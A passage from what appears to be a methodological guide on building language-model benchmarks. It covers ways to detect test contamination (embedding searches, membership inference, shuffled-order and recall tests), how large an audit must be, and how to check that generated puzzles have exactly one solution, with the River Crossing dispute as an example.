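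Precision for the additional items was therefore 81%, but recall is unknown. The small number of extra matches could mean that paraphrases are rare in this corpus, or that the method misses most of them. The method compares single words, so it can't match "U.S." with "United States". It would probably find Nadia's item with the changed price but not the paraphrase, which gives the prices before the quantities.

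### Comparing meanings

A search that uses embeddings can find a paraphrase that shares no phrase with the original. An embedding represents a whole text as a list of numbers, usually hundreds or thousands, and texts with similar meanings have similar lists. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity. To calculate it, a program multiplies the two lists number by number, adds the products and divides the sum by the product of the two lists' lengths, where a list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. The result is 1 for lists that point in the same direction and around 0 for unrelated ones.

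Suppose embeddings had only three numbers and a model produced the following ones:

| Text | Embedding | Cosine similarity to Nadia's item |
|---|---|---|
| Nadia's item | (0.8, 0.5, 0.1) | 1.00 |
| Paraphrase from the previous table | (0.7, 0.6, 0.2) | 0.98 |
| "In how many orders can Nadia line up 20 pencils and 4 notebooks?" | (0.6, 0.3, 0.6) | 0.81 |
| A question about a train timetable | (0.1, 0.4, 0.9) | 0.39 |

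For the paraphrase, the products add up to 0.88 and the lengths are 0.949 and 0.943, so the similarity is 0.88/0.895, or 0.98. A search for the two closest texts finds the paraphrase, which scored zero on every word and character measure. But it also returns the question about orders, which has a completely different solution. A judge therefore has to read each pair and decide whether both texts pose the same problem.

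Yang and colleagues proposed this combination in 2023, after showing that n-gram filters miss rephrased test items. They had a language model rewrite each test item, trying again if a filter still detected it, and then trained small models on the rewritten items. Llama 2 13B's accuracy rose from 28.7% to 95.3% on GSM8K and from 54.8% to 85.9% on MMLU. These scores were similar to GPT-4's at the time.

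They then compared detection methods on three MMLU subjects. For each subject they used 100 pairs of a question and its rewritten version, and 100 random pairs. The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision and recall and equal 1 only if both are perfect.

| Method | English paraphrases | Chinese translations |
|---|---|---|
| 10-word overlap | 0 | 0 |
| Embeddings without multilingual training | 0.81–0.99 | 0–0.18 |
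| Multilingual embeddings | 0.11–0.99 | 0.94–1.00 |
| Embedding search and judge | 0.94–0.97 | 0.95–0.99 |

A builder can expect somewhat lower precision in practice, because duplicates made up half of these pairs but are very rare among the pairs in a real search.

The large gains in accuracy also came from heavy exposure. For MMLU, the models went through the rewritten test 16 times. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained small models, with at most 344 million parameters, from scratch on web text mixed with copies of MATH, a human-written set of competition problems. Without the copies, the models could solve almost nothing. With about 100 copies, accuracy jumped on the original problems but stayed at or near zero on versions with new wording or different numbers. Larger models are probably better at connecting two versions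 of a problem, so paraphrases should matter more for them.

### Duplicates in the training data of Olmo 3

In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) looked for duplicates at all three levels in the training corpus of Olmo 3, a language model whose developers publish its training data. They define a training text as a duplicate of a test item if learning to solve the text is enough to solve the item.

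One study computed embeddings for about 260 gigabytes of training text, covering a random 1% of the data for the first stage of training and all the data for the later stages. It searched this text for items from two human-written programming tests. MBPP has short tasks for beginners, and the other has harder problems from the competition site CodeForces. For each item, the study took the 100 most similar texts in each of five datasets. One model judged every pair of item and text, and a stronger model rechecked the pairs the first had flagged.

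All MBPP items and 75.9% of the CodeForces problems had at least one duplicate. Checking only the closest match would have found duplicates for just 28.4% of the CodeForces problems. The researchers also searched for items from two reasoning tests and found verbatim copies of at least 49.5% of the logic puzzles in ZebraLogic, an error the Olmo team has since fixed, but no duplicates of the long murder mysteries in MuSR.

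Spiesberger and colleagues then ran standard filters on the confirmed duplicates, including the filters that developers had described for their own models:

| Filter | CodeForces duplicates removed | MBPP duplicates removed |
|---|---|---|
| 50-character match (GPT-4) | 6.52% | 0.27% |
| 13-word overlap (GPT-3) | 6.09% | 0.10% |
| Olmo 3's own filter | 5.83% | 0.10% |
| Claude Opus 4.5's filter | 0.78% | 0.04% |
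| MinHash with 13-word overlap | 0.09% | 0.00% |
| All filters combined | 10.87% | 0.57% |

No single filter removed more than 6.52%. The Olmo team had already filtered its data, which probably removed some of the easiest copies to detect, so this figure is not quite a fair measure of the filters' recall.

Spiesberger and colleagues checked the judge against 190 pairs that they had labelled by hand. It recognised at least 96% of the pairs with the same task, but when the test item was a special case of the training text, it missed 30.4% of the CodeForces pairs and 16.5% of the MBPP pairs. It wrongly flagged at most 5.5% of the pairs in any category of non-duplicates. Because the judge missed more pairs than it wrongly flagged, they treat their results as lower bounds.

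That is less certain for the share of items with at least one duplicate. Each CodeForces problem had up to 500 candidates, and the search confirmed 1,150 pairs, or about 2.5 per problem. The two judges would produce that many pairs by mistake if together they wrongly accepted 0.5% of the candidates. Such mistakes are unlikely to explain all the pairs, because a quarter were near-verbatim copies or paraphrases in the same language, which are hard to misjudge. The share of candidates confirmed as duplicates also rose steeply with cosine similarity, from under 1% below 0.35 to 60–85% above 0.8.

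To measure the effect on scores, the researchers split each test in half. They trained Olmo 3 on exact copies or newly made duplicates of one half, with worked solutions from a stronger model, and tested it on both halves.

| Test and training data | Accuracy before | Half used for training | Other half |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR, exact copies | 66.0% | 87.9% | 87.3% |
| MuSR, duplicates | 66.0% | 85.7–87.5% | 86.0–87.9% |
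| ZebraLogic, exact copies | 36.9% | 48.4% | 43.4% |
| ZebraLogic, duplicates | 36.9% | 28.0–39.2% | 28.4–36.8% |
| MBPP, exact copies | 46.4% | 63.0% | 48.8% |
| MBPP, duplicates | 46.4% | 55.1% | 53.6% |

Training on duplicates raised accuracy by about 20 points on both halves of MuSR, so the model must have learned something about this type of puzzle and not just individual answers. Training on texts that were similar but not duplicates barely helped. On MBPP, the gain on the other half was about 7 points. On ZebraLogic, training on duplicates barely helped, and duplicates that combined three kinds of rewriting lowered accuracy by almost 9 points.

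Spiesberger and colleagues call the gains shallow when they extend to the rest of a test but not to related tests. The evidence that the gains are shallow is mixed. Accuracy on a second set of mysteries stayed flat after training on MuSR, but Olmo 3 scored close to chance on that set, so the comparison is weak. After training on MBPP duplicates, accuracy on HumanEval rose from 55.3% to 67.0%, which looks more like a general improvement in programming.

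A further experiment used a more realistic amount of contamination, with four duplicates of each MuSR item among 10,000 training examples. After ten passes through the data, three models scored 10 to 11 points higher on the other half than the same models trained on clean data. More than half of the gap for Olmo 3 came from a late drop in the clean model's accuracy. The rate of four in 10,000 came from an estimate for MBPP, because the search had found no natural duplicates of MuSR items.

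The MuSR result is the most worrying for people who generate tests. Replacing leaked items with new ones from the same generator may not remove a model's advantage, because the advantage can extend to items that no training text duplicates.

### When an easy item can be novel

The finding that every MBPP item has a duplicate depends on a broad definition of "duplicate". In 63.2% of the CodeForces pairs and 42.9% of a sample of MBPP pairs, the two texts posed different problems that the same algorithm solves. Copies, paraphrases and translations, including translations into another programming language, made up only 27% of the CodeForces pairs and 30% of the MBPP sample.

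One MBPP item asks for a function that computes the volume of a sphere, and its duplicate is a one-line function in another programming language. If such a match counts as a duplicate, a novel task for beginners is nearly impossible to write, because somebody has already published a solution to almost anything a beginner can do. The 100% figure may therefore reflect how elementary MBPP is more than any unusual leak into Olmo 3's data.

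In another pair, the task in the MBPP item is to find the largest difference between the number of 0s and 1s in any stretch of a binary string, and the task in its duplicate is to find the largest sum of any stretch of a list of numbers. If each 0 counts as +1 and each 1 as −1, the first problem becomes the second. A model trained on the second problem still has to make this connection, which is the difficult part of some tests.

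Angulo and colleagues offer a sensible way to decide such cases. They argue that earlier access is contamination only if it lets a system reach its score by some means other than the ability the test claims to measure. If a test claims to measure basic programming, a copied question is contamination but a familiar algorithm is not. If it claims to measure how well a model handles unfamiliar problems, shared solutions count too. The builder should decide what the test claims to measure before searching, and report the matches separately for each level.

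### Setting a threshold

A cosine similarity threshold from one project rarely suits another. Yang and colleagues used 0.5 for MMLU. For code, they needed 0.9 with one embedding model and 0.6 with another. Even within MMLU, a threshold of 0.8 worked for abstract algebra but missed paraphrases in sociology, and 0.4 would have flagged many unrelated algebra questions.

The builder therefore has to calibrate the threshold on items from the same test. One way is to take a few hundred items and produce a paraphrase, a translation and a version with a new story for each, to serve as known duplicates. The builder also needs pairs that look similar but that a person has judged to be different, because random pairs are so easy to tell apart that almost any threshold would look good.

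Suppose a search returns the five closest texts for each of 1,000 items, and 100 of the 5,000 pairs are real duplicates:

| Threshold | Duplicates above it | Other pairs above it | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 40 | 15 | 73% | 40% |
| 0.6 | 80 | 120 | 40% | 80% |
| 0.4 | 98 | 1,500 | 6% | 98% |

No threshold alone gives both good precision and good recall. If a judge then checks the pairs that pass the threshold, the lowest threshold works best. A judge that flags 90% of the duplicates and 2% of the other pairs would pass on 88 duplicates and 30 false alarms, for a recall of 88% and a precision of 75%. This takes 1,598 calls to the judge and leaves 118 pairs, which a person can read. A duplicate that was not among the five closest texts will be missed at any threshold, so the builder should also try a deeper search on a sample of items.

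### When the training data are closed

Most leading developers do not publish their training data, so a builder can only search texts that the model may have learned from. Finding no match in one collection does not rule out a match in another. Xu and colleagues found that 0.2% of GSM8K questions were contaminated in their large filtered collection, compared with 5.5% in one web snapshot from early 2025 and 0.8% in the next. For SQuAD, the rate rose from 2.7% to 33.0% between the same two snapshots.

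Searching only a sample of a corpus can also miss an item. If the corpus contains one copy, a random 1% of the text has a 1% chance of including it. Even with 100 copies scattered through the corpus, the chance of finding at least one is only 63%.

Developers' own filters offer limited reassurance. Spiesberger and colleagues reviewed the published descriptions for nine models released up to 2025. Every method the developers named compared words or characters. Only the Gemini 2.5 description mentioned comparing meanings, and it gave no details. Developers also train on large amounts of private machine-written text that outsiders can't search, some of it deliberately rephrased from other sources.

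For closed models, Angulo and colleagues recommend allowing people to report overlap between a test and the training data as "unknown". A test builder can still report which collections they searched and when, what method and threshold they used, how many candidates they examined per item, and how many matches they found at each level. Stronger evidence about a closed model has to come from how it behaves on the test items.

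## Testing whether a model has already seen an item

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training raises the probabilities of the tokens in the training data, so a text the model has seen should get higher probabilities than a similar text it has not seen. Membership inference uses such differences in a model's behaviour to decide whether a given text was in its training data. An auditor can try it even when the data are secret, but most methods need the token probabilities. *Membership Inference on LLMs in the Wild* (2026) notes that companies that sell access to a model typically return only the text it generates.

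### Scoring a single text

The simplest score is the loss, which an auditor calculates by averaging the negative logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to each token in the text. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss, so a model that gave every token a probability of 1/4 would have a perplexity of 4. The auditor picks a threshold and treats any text with a lower perplexity as seen.

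A low perplexity may only mean that the text is easy to predict. Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*, therefore proposed looking only at the least likely tokens. An unseen text usually contains a few words to which the model gives very low probabilities, and a seen text is less likely to. Their score, Min-K% Prob, is the average log-probability of the *k*% of tokens with the lowest probabilities. They set *k* to 20. Here is how it would work for two invented texts of ten tokens each:

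| | Eight most likely tokens | Two least likely tokens | Perplexity | Min-20% score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seen text | 0.5 each | 0.2 and 0.2 | 2.40 | −1.61 |
| Unseen text | 0.8 each | 0.05 and 0.02 | 2.39 | −3.45 |

The Min-20% score can separate these texts even though perplexity can't. But according to *Pretraining Data Detection for Large Language Models* (2024), the score tends to classify an unseen text as training data if the text consists of common words.

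*Membership Inference Attacks against Language Models via Neighbourhood Comparison* (2023) proposed another approach, which compares a text with slightly altered versions of itself, called neighbours. A neighbour of Nadia's item might have "purchases" instead of "buys". The score is the average of log(*P*(original)/*P*(neighbour)) over the neighbours, where *P* is the probability the model assigns to a text. If the model has memorised the original wording, small changes should lower the probability sharply, and the score should be high.

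The neighbours give an estimate of how likely the text would be if the model had never seen it. *Machine Text Detectors are Membership Inference Attacks* (Koike, Dugan and colleagues, 2025) proves that for an idealised model that fits its training data perfectly, the best possible score is the text's probability under the model divided by its probability in human writing generally. Nobody knows the second probability, so methods approximate it. Some use a second language model, and one, called Zlib after a compression program, divides the model's loss by the size of the compressed text.

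### How well the scores separate seen from unseen texts

Researchers usually report the AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen seen text gets a higher membership score than a randomly chosen unseen one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Shi, Ajith and colleagues compared 394 Wikipedia pages about events from before 2017 with 394 event pages created after the start of 2023, too late for the tested models to have seen them. Min-K% had an average AUC of 0.72, against 0.67 for perplexity and 0.65 for the comparison with neighbours.

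But someone could separate these pages without consulting a language model. *SoK* (2024), a critical review of the field, describes a classifier that uses only which words a text contains. Years were the most useful words for classifying the Wikipedia pages. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024) found that similarly simple methods could reliably separate the seen and unseen texts used to evaluate membership inference, and concluded that those evaluations can't be trusted. The dates may also explain why Min-K% did almost as well on paraphrases of the Wikipedia pages as on the originals, since a paraphrase usually keeps the year.

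Scores meant to distinguish seen texts from unseen ones do much worse when both come from the same source. Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, describes the results of *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) as barely above chance. The 2024 paper offers two explanations. A model usually goes through a huge dataset about once, so a single text may leave little trace, and seen and unseen texts may overlap so much that the distinction blurs.

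*OLMO-DETECT* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) is the most careful comparison. It used OLMo 2, whose training data are public, and selected seen and unseen texts with similar word frequencies and, where possible, similar dates and quality. A classifier given only the words did no better than guessing. Zlib, one of the oldest methods, was the best of the 15 that need no labelled examples, with an average AUC of 0.68. Perplexity reached 0.65 and the comparison with neighbours 0.59. Three methods trained on labelled examples did no better than Zlib.

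An AUC of 0.68 is too low for judging individual items. Suppose a model has seen 100 of a test's 1,000 items, and an auditor sets the threshold so that the check wrongly flags 5% of the unseen items. If the scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, the check will flag about 16 seen items and 45 unseen ones, giving a precision of 26% and a recall of 16%.

Detection worked better than average on problems from GSM8K, where the more effective methods reached an average AUC of 0.88 and Zlib reached 0.99 on the largest model. Repetition doesn't fully explain this, because web pages that appeared more often in the training data were much harder to detect. Test builders may therefore find mathematical word problems easier to check than most texts, at least in their original wording.

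The same study shows how much a poor comparison set can distort a result. When Shi, Xiang and colleagues stopped matching the texts, perplexity's AUC rose by 0.29 on a collection of mathematical web pages, while Zlib's fell by 0.31. The largest change for any method was 0.42.

### Comparing a test's order with shuffled orders

Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023), in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, test for contamination without a comparison set. The order of the items in a test is often arbitrary, so a model that has never seen the test should not assign the published order a higher probability than any other. Memorising the file raises the probability of the published order.

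The auditor cuts the file into blocks of neighbouring items. For each block, the auditor computes the model's log-probability for the items in their published order and subtracts the average log-probability over many random shuffles of the same items. A statistical test then checks whether the average difference across the blocks is greater than zero. Its p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if the model had not seen the file.

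Oren and colleagues trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on Wikipedia text mixed with known test sets to find out how many copies of a test set must appear in the training data for the test to detect them. With one copy, the p-values were between 0.16 and 0.48, which is no evidence of exposure. With ten or more copies, all were below one in ten billion. Detection became reliable at around four copies.

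Oren and colleagues then tried eight public benchmarks on models such as Llama 2 and Mistral 7B and found little evidence of contamination. MMLU was difficult to test because the order of the items in at least 14 of its 57 files did not seem arbitrary. They ask test builders to shuffle their items before publication and to say they did so. This takes almost no effort, and people who build tests from generated items should do it too.

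The shuffled-order test detects only whether a model has seen the file as published, so it misses paraphrases, copies in a different order and items that leaked one at a time. It can't find anything in a newly generated test, because no model has seen the file. But if the items come from a public seed set, the builder can run the shuffled-order test on that set.

### Adding other items to the prompt

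*Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues, 2025) introduces Contamination Detection via Context (CoDeC), which tests whether a dataset was in a model's training data. The auditor computes the average log-probability the model assigns to an item's tokens, puts another item from the same dataset in front of it, and computes the average again. If the dataset is unseen, the extra item usually raises the average, because it shows the model the format and vocabulary. If the dataset was in the training data, the extra item adds little and may lower the average by disrupting what the model has memorised. The contamination score is the percentage of items whose average falls, so a fall for 850 of 1,000 items gives a score of 85%.

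Zawalski and colleagues treat CoDeC scores above 80% as a warning sign. Most unseen datasets scored below 20%, but some reached 60%, so the researchers recommend comparing several models on the same dataset. CoDeC separated datasets that models had trained on from newer ones almost perfectly, with an AUC of 99.9%, but the two groups also differed in content, which could explain some of the separation. Fine-tuning experiments provide better evidence. When the researchers trained models further on a chosen dataset, its score always rose above 90%.

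In those experiments, training on part of MMLU also raised the score for unseen MMLU questions. A high score may therefore mean only that the model trained on similar material. That could still be useful to know for a generated test, because Spiesberger and colleagues found that training on duplicates of some items can raise accuracy on the rest of a test.

### How often audits reach the right conclusion

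*The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert, 2026) tested CoDeC and two other dataset-level methods on 25 models with known training data. Only 201 of the 335 outcomes (60%) were correct.

LLM Dataset Inference combines weak evidence from many texts. It computes several membership scores for each text in the suspect dataset and in a comparison set that the model has not seen. It uses some of the texts to learn how to weight the scores, and the rest to test whether the suspect dataset looks more familiar to the model, on average, than the comparison set. For auditors without a comparison set, Post-Hoc Dataset Inference trains a small model to write one.

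| Method | Correct on parts of a known training corpus | Correct on all tasks |
|---|---|---|
| LLM Dataset Inference | 28 of 32 | 105 of 144 |
| Post-Hoc Dataset Inference | 12 of 32 | 25 of 47 |
| CoDeC | 16 of 32 | 71 of 144 |

In the first column, the model had seen half of the 32 datasets, so always answering "not seen" would also have been right 16 times. CoDeC gave high scores to all 32, including the held-out parts. In the later tasks, some of its scores were inconclusive, and these totals count them as incorrect.

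LLM Dataset Inference did well with a suitable comparison set but failed when that set differed from the texts being tested. It wrongly flagged the training questions of MMLU and of DROP, a reading test, as part of OLMo 2's training data. Zarzecki and colleagues had compared these questions with each benchmark's test questions, which probably differed in difficulty or style. Post-Hoc Dataset Inference failed mainly because 2,000 texts were too few to train a good generator. A classifier could easily tell the real texts from the generated ones, and this difference hid any sign of memorisation. With generators trained on far more text, the method was right in 23 of 32 cases instead of 12.

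### Asking a model to recall an item

An auditor who can't see a model's token probabilities can ask the model to reproduce the item. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) describes an automated version of this test. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 human-written programming tasks in which a model must fix reported problems in public software projects.

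OpenAI instructed one model, GPT-5, to question three others: GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. For each task, GPT-5 received the description, the original programmers' fix and the tests. It had 15 turns to try different prompts, and after each turn a judge rated how much new information about the task the other model had revealed. A second judge checked whether GPT-5 had given the answer away in its questions in the strongest cases. People then reviewed the examples OpenAI published.

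All three models reproduced the fix or details of the text for some tasks. Given part of a task's description, GPT-5.2 produced the exact fix. Claude Opus 4.5 gave the right file and function and reproduced a programmer's comment word for word. Given only a task's ID, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of the description and a corrected search pattern, with the right line numbers.

Some of these examples are stronger evidence of recall than others. GPT-5.2's fix was two short lines, and the description nearly stated what they should do, so a good programmer might have guessed them. Nobody would guess the exact wording of a comment, so details like this are the best evidence in a recall probe. A builder can look for similar details in other tests, such as an odd name or a misprint.

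A model's ability to recall a detail doesn't show where it learned it. In one task, the hidden tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description never mentioned. GPT-5.2's written reasoning referred to the parameter and the software version that introduced it, but the model could have learned both from the project's public release notes. OpenAI also does not report how many of the 500 tasks showed strong evidence of prior exposure. It ran the same probe on SWE-bench Pro, a newer set of programming tasks, where such cases were much rarer and no model reproduced a complete fix verbatim.

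### Why generated items are harder to test

Even if a model has memorised a seed item, the exact wording of an item generated from it may never have been in any training data. For example, a model that can recite the question about Peter's popsicles may not be especially familiar with the generated item "Nadia buys 20 pencils".

He, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *LogitTrace*, measured how much rephrasing an item weakens these tests. They collected competition problems that four models could complete word for word from partial text, and had another model rephrase them. An exact-completion test detected all the originals, because the problems had been chosen that way, but only 4–19% of the rephrased versions. For three of the models, a perplexity test detected 88–96% of the originals and 29–38% of the rephrased versions. For the fourth, it wrongly flagged about 40% of the clean problems, so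 it was of little use even with the original wording.

Training on a paraphrase of a test item can make the original item more familiar to a model. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, trained a small model further on text that included four copies of items from SQuAD, or altered versions of them. They measured how much more familiar the original items had become, in units of the spread of scores in an otherwise identical model trained without the items. The effect was 1.01 for exact copies, 0.70 for paraphrases, 0.44 for items with shuffled words and about zero for answers alone. The test came at most a few hundred training steps after the exposure, so the effects of exposure much earlier in a long training run are probably weaker.

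Generated items can also look familiar when they are new. A language model tends to write text that language models find likely, and most membership scores measure exactly that. Naseh and Mireshghallah (2025), in *Synthetic Data Can Mislead Evaluations*, took Wikipedia texts that the model GPT-Neo had trained on and compared them with unseen texts. They then replaced the unseen texts with new ones, for which another model had continued the first 30 tokens of each original. The table shows the AUC for three scores:

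| Author of the unseen texts | Loss | Min-K% | Zlib |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.65 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.75 |
| GPT-Neo itself | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.69 |

An AUC of 0.20 means that the new machine-written text looked more familiar than the real training text in 80% of comparisons, even though a different model had written it. The effect was weaker on scientific papers, where the AUC for loss with text from GPT-3.5 was 0.61. These results come from older models and continuations of articles, so the size of the effect on generated test items is unknown. But the cause is unlikely to disappear, because Koike and colleagues prove that the ideal score for membership inference is also the ideal score for detecting machine-written text. A detector designed for machine-written text also performed best of those they tried for membership inference.

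Zlib's AUC rose from 0.62 to 0.96 when Llama 2 wrote the unseen texts. Naseh and Mireshghallah regard Zlib as more robust because its AUC stayed above 0.5, but the rise probably means that Zlib also reacts to machine-written style, though in the opposite direction. It could therefore make a generated item look new when the model has seen it.

The remedy is to compare generated items only with other generated items. Braun argues that a comparison set is suitable only if someone who sees the texts alone can't tell which set they came from, and notes that most benchmarks have no such set. A builder with a generator can easily make one by generating, say, 2,000 items, publishing a random half and keeping the other half secret. Both halves have the same style, so if the published half is more familiar to a later model, those items probably leaked into its training data. This comparison can't show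 whether the seed items leaked too, because both halves were generated from the same seed items.

### How many items an audit needs

A test may find nothing either because the model hasn't seen the items or because the audit is too small to detect that it has. Shihab and colleagues give a formula for the minimum audit size. Let *a* be the exposed fraction, meaning the share of items the model has seen. Let *e* be the efficacy of the membership score, meaning the difference between the average scores of seen and unseen items, divided by the standard deviation of the unseen items' scores.

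If the model has seen a fraction *a* of the items, the average score of the whole test shifts by *a* × *e* standard deviations. The random error of an average over *m* items is 1/√*m* standard deviations. To have an 80% chance of detecting the shift (80% power) with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the shift must be 2.486 times as large as the random error. This number is the sum of 1.645, for the 5% risk, and 0.841, for the 80% chance. The audit therefore needs about

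*m* = (2.486/(*a* × *e*))²

items. The middle column below uses the efficacy that corresponds to an AUC of 0.68, again assuming bell curves of equal width.

| Exposed fraction | *e* = 1 | *e* = 0.66 | *e* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25 | 57 | 275 |
| 10% | 620 | 1,400 | 6,900 |
| 2% | 15,500 | 35,500 | 172,000 |

If the model has seen a tenth of the items, an audit with an efficacy of 1 needs about 620 items, and one with an efficacy of 0.3 needs about 6,900. Few tests are that large. The formula also assumes that the comparison set is much larger than the test. If the two are the same size, each needs twice as many items as the formula gives.

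A generated test may have far fewer independent items than questions. Shihab and colleagues count near-duplicates as one item because each provides almost the same evidence. A thousand questions from 50 templates might therefore count as little more than 50 items.

The formula underestimates the number of items needed when samples are small. Shihab and colleagues tried it in nine settings where the seen and unseen texts were well matched, and its estimate was too low every time. The audits were meant to have 80% power but had between 1% and 74%. The formula typically gave about 60% of the number of items needed. The researchers suspect that the bell-curve approximation breaks down for samples of a few dozen items or fewer, but they did not isolate the cause. In a separate experiment, the formula gave sizes between 208 and 371 items, and the audits reached 80% power by 256 or 512, the next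 sizes tested. The figures of 620 and 6,900 are therefore probably the right order of magnitude, but a cautious builder would add a margin.

A better way to plan an audit is to simulate it. The builder draws random samples from items known to be seen or unseen, runs the planned test on each sample, and increases the sample size until the test succeeds often enough. In the eight settings where this produced a plan, the actual power was between 78.5% and 92%. In the ninth, the simulation correctly produced no plan, whereas the formula gave a sample size of 22 items, at which the audit had only 1% power.

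### What a positive and a negative result mean

Positive results on these tests support different claims. If a model recalls an unguessable detail, the item or the public material behind it was almost certainly in the training data, but this is not evidence about the other items. A very low p-value in the shuffled-order test shows that the model trained on the file, as long as the published order was arbitrary. A high CoDeC score supports only the weaker claim that the model trained on the dataset or something similar. Low perplexity on one generated item supports no claim, because of the style effect.

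None of these results shows how much the exposure raised the model's score. Braun cites earlier experiments in which models had memorised test items but did not use them to answer. A builder can estimate this effect by measuring how far accuracy drops on fresh variants of the items.

The builder needs to report a negative result with the smallest exposure that the audit could have detected. Rearranging the formula gives *a* = 2.486/(*e* × √*m*). With 1,000 items and an efficacy of 0.3, *a* is 26%. The builder can then report that the audit would probably have detected exposure of about a quarter of the items but can't rule out exposure of a tenth. Oren and colleagues interpret their negative results this way. Because their test had worked on known copies, they consider it unlikely that the models had seen most of the benchmarks more than 2 to 10 times.

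For a closed model, an auditor usually has no items that the model is known to have seen, so the efficacy of the detection method is unknown. The auditor can only assume several values for it and calculate what the audit would have detected at each. For a generated test, even a negative result from a large audit is evidence only about the wording of the items. The model may still have trained on the seed items they were generated from, or on thousands of other problems from the same generator.

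## Checking that an item can be solved and has one answer

A novel item may still have no answer or more than one. To check, a builder can set the answer key aside and count the answers that fit everything the solver receives. A valid item has exactly one. No answer fits if the conditions contradict each other, and several may fit if a premise is missing or the wording has two readings.

### Counting a puzzle's solutions

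For a small puzzle, a program can simply try every arrangement. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo have a cat, a dog and a fish, one each, which allows six arrangements. A generator writes four clues:

1. Ana does not have the cat.
2. Cleo does not have the cat.
3. Ana does not have the fish.
4. Cleo does not have the fish.

| Clues used | Arrangements left (Ana, Ben, Cleo) | Who has the dog? | Who has the cat? |
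|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | dog, cat, fish; or fish, cat, dog | Ana or Cleo | Ben |
| 1 to 3 | dog, cat, fish | Ana | Ben |
| 1 to 4 | none | no answer | no answer |

With clues 1 and 2, the puzzle has two solutions, but the question about the cat still has only one answer. The program should therefore count distinct answers to the question as well as solutions to the puzzle. With all four clues, Ben must have both the cat and the fish, which is impossible. Each clue looks fine on its own, so a reader could easily miss the contradiction.

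Larger puzzles have too many possible arrangements to list, but a constraint solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of conditions, can rule out large groups of arrangements at once. The builder uses it to find one solution, adds the condition that the answer must differ from that solution, and runs it again. If the second search proves that no other solution exists, the answer is unique, but a search that runs out of time doesn't show whether there is another one. The builder should also take the conditions from the item's final text, because the generator's list may include a clue that the text omits.

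### The river-crossing case

Skipping this check led to a well-known dispute in June 2025. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) tested reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer, on four puzzles that a program can make steadily larger. Accuracy collapsed to almost zero beyond a certain puzzle size. Near that point, the models began to write less reasoning, although they had plenty of room for more. The researchers concluded that the models lacked general problem-solving ability and might face fundamental barriers.

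In River Crossing, one of the puzzles, actors and their agents must cross a river by boat. The boat can't travel empty, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. The boat held two people for puzzles with two or three actor-agent pairs and three people for larger groups. A simulator checked every move.

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, pointed out that six or more pairs can't cross the river in a boat that holds three. The models had therefore scored zero for failing to solve puzzles that have no solution.

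A boat for three cannot take six or more pairs across. When there are agents on both banks, every actor must be with their own agent, so the boat can carry only one complete pair at a time. At most three agents can cross on the first trip that takes any, and one pair must bring the boat back, which leaves at most two pairs on the far bank. After that, each round trip takes one pair over and brings one back. The puzzle can end only if all the remaining agents cross at once, and the boat holds three, so the limit is five pairs. A boat for four can move any number of pairs, because it takes two over and brings one back.

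A builder could also have found the error by having a program search every reachable position. Each person and the boat must be on one of two banks, so *n* pairs have 2^(2*n* + 1) possible positions, as *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) notes. For six pairs, that is 8,192, of which only 380 obey the safety rule on both banks. The program starts from the first position, adds every position that is one safe crossing away, and repeats until it finds no new ones. If the goal is not among the positions found, the puzzle has no solution. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) reports a preliminary analysis of this kind for its own River Crossing dataset. It found that the puzzle can be solved for up to three pairs with a boat that holds two and up to five pairs with a boat that holds three. With a boat that holds four,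 it could be solved in every case tested.

The error invalidates the River Crossing results for six or more pairs. The zero scores on those instances are not evidence about the models. Any drop in the amount of reasoning isn't either, because giving up early on an impossible task is sensible. Averages over all four puzzles are also hard to interpret if they include these instances.

But the error doesn't explain the failures on smaller instances. Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed with three pairs, which takes 11 moves, and made only about four valid moves before its first mistake. In a revised version of the paper, Shojaee and colleagues limited the puzzle to five pairs and maintained that their finding of a collapse, which starts at three pairs, still holds. The other three puzzles can be solved at every size, so the error doesn't affect them.

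Lawsen objected separately to one of these, Tower of Hanoi, in which a solver moves a stack of *n* disks between pegs in at least 2^*n* − 1 moves. Lawsen argued that the models stopped because the list of moves was too long to write out. By Lawsen's estimate, however, the limit on response length allowed about 12 disks, and most models failed before 9. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, and the model still failed consistently with about 8 or more disks. Response length is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation.

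The same researchers repeated River Crossing with only solvable instances, running each ten times. Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably moved 100 pairs in a boat for four but struggled with four or five pairs in a boat for three. They regard the 100-pair result as a sign of strong reasoning, but the solver only has to repeat "two pairs over, one pair back" for 197 crossings. The result shows that the number of pairs is a poor measure of difficulty, but not that the models Apple tested would have passed, because Gemini 2.5 Pro was not one of them. The paper's discussion also wrongly describes instances with more than five pairs and a boat for three as having many solutions.

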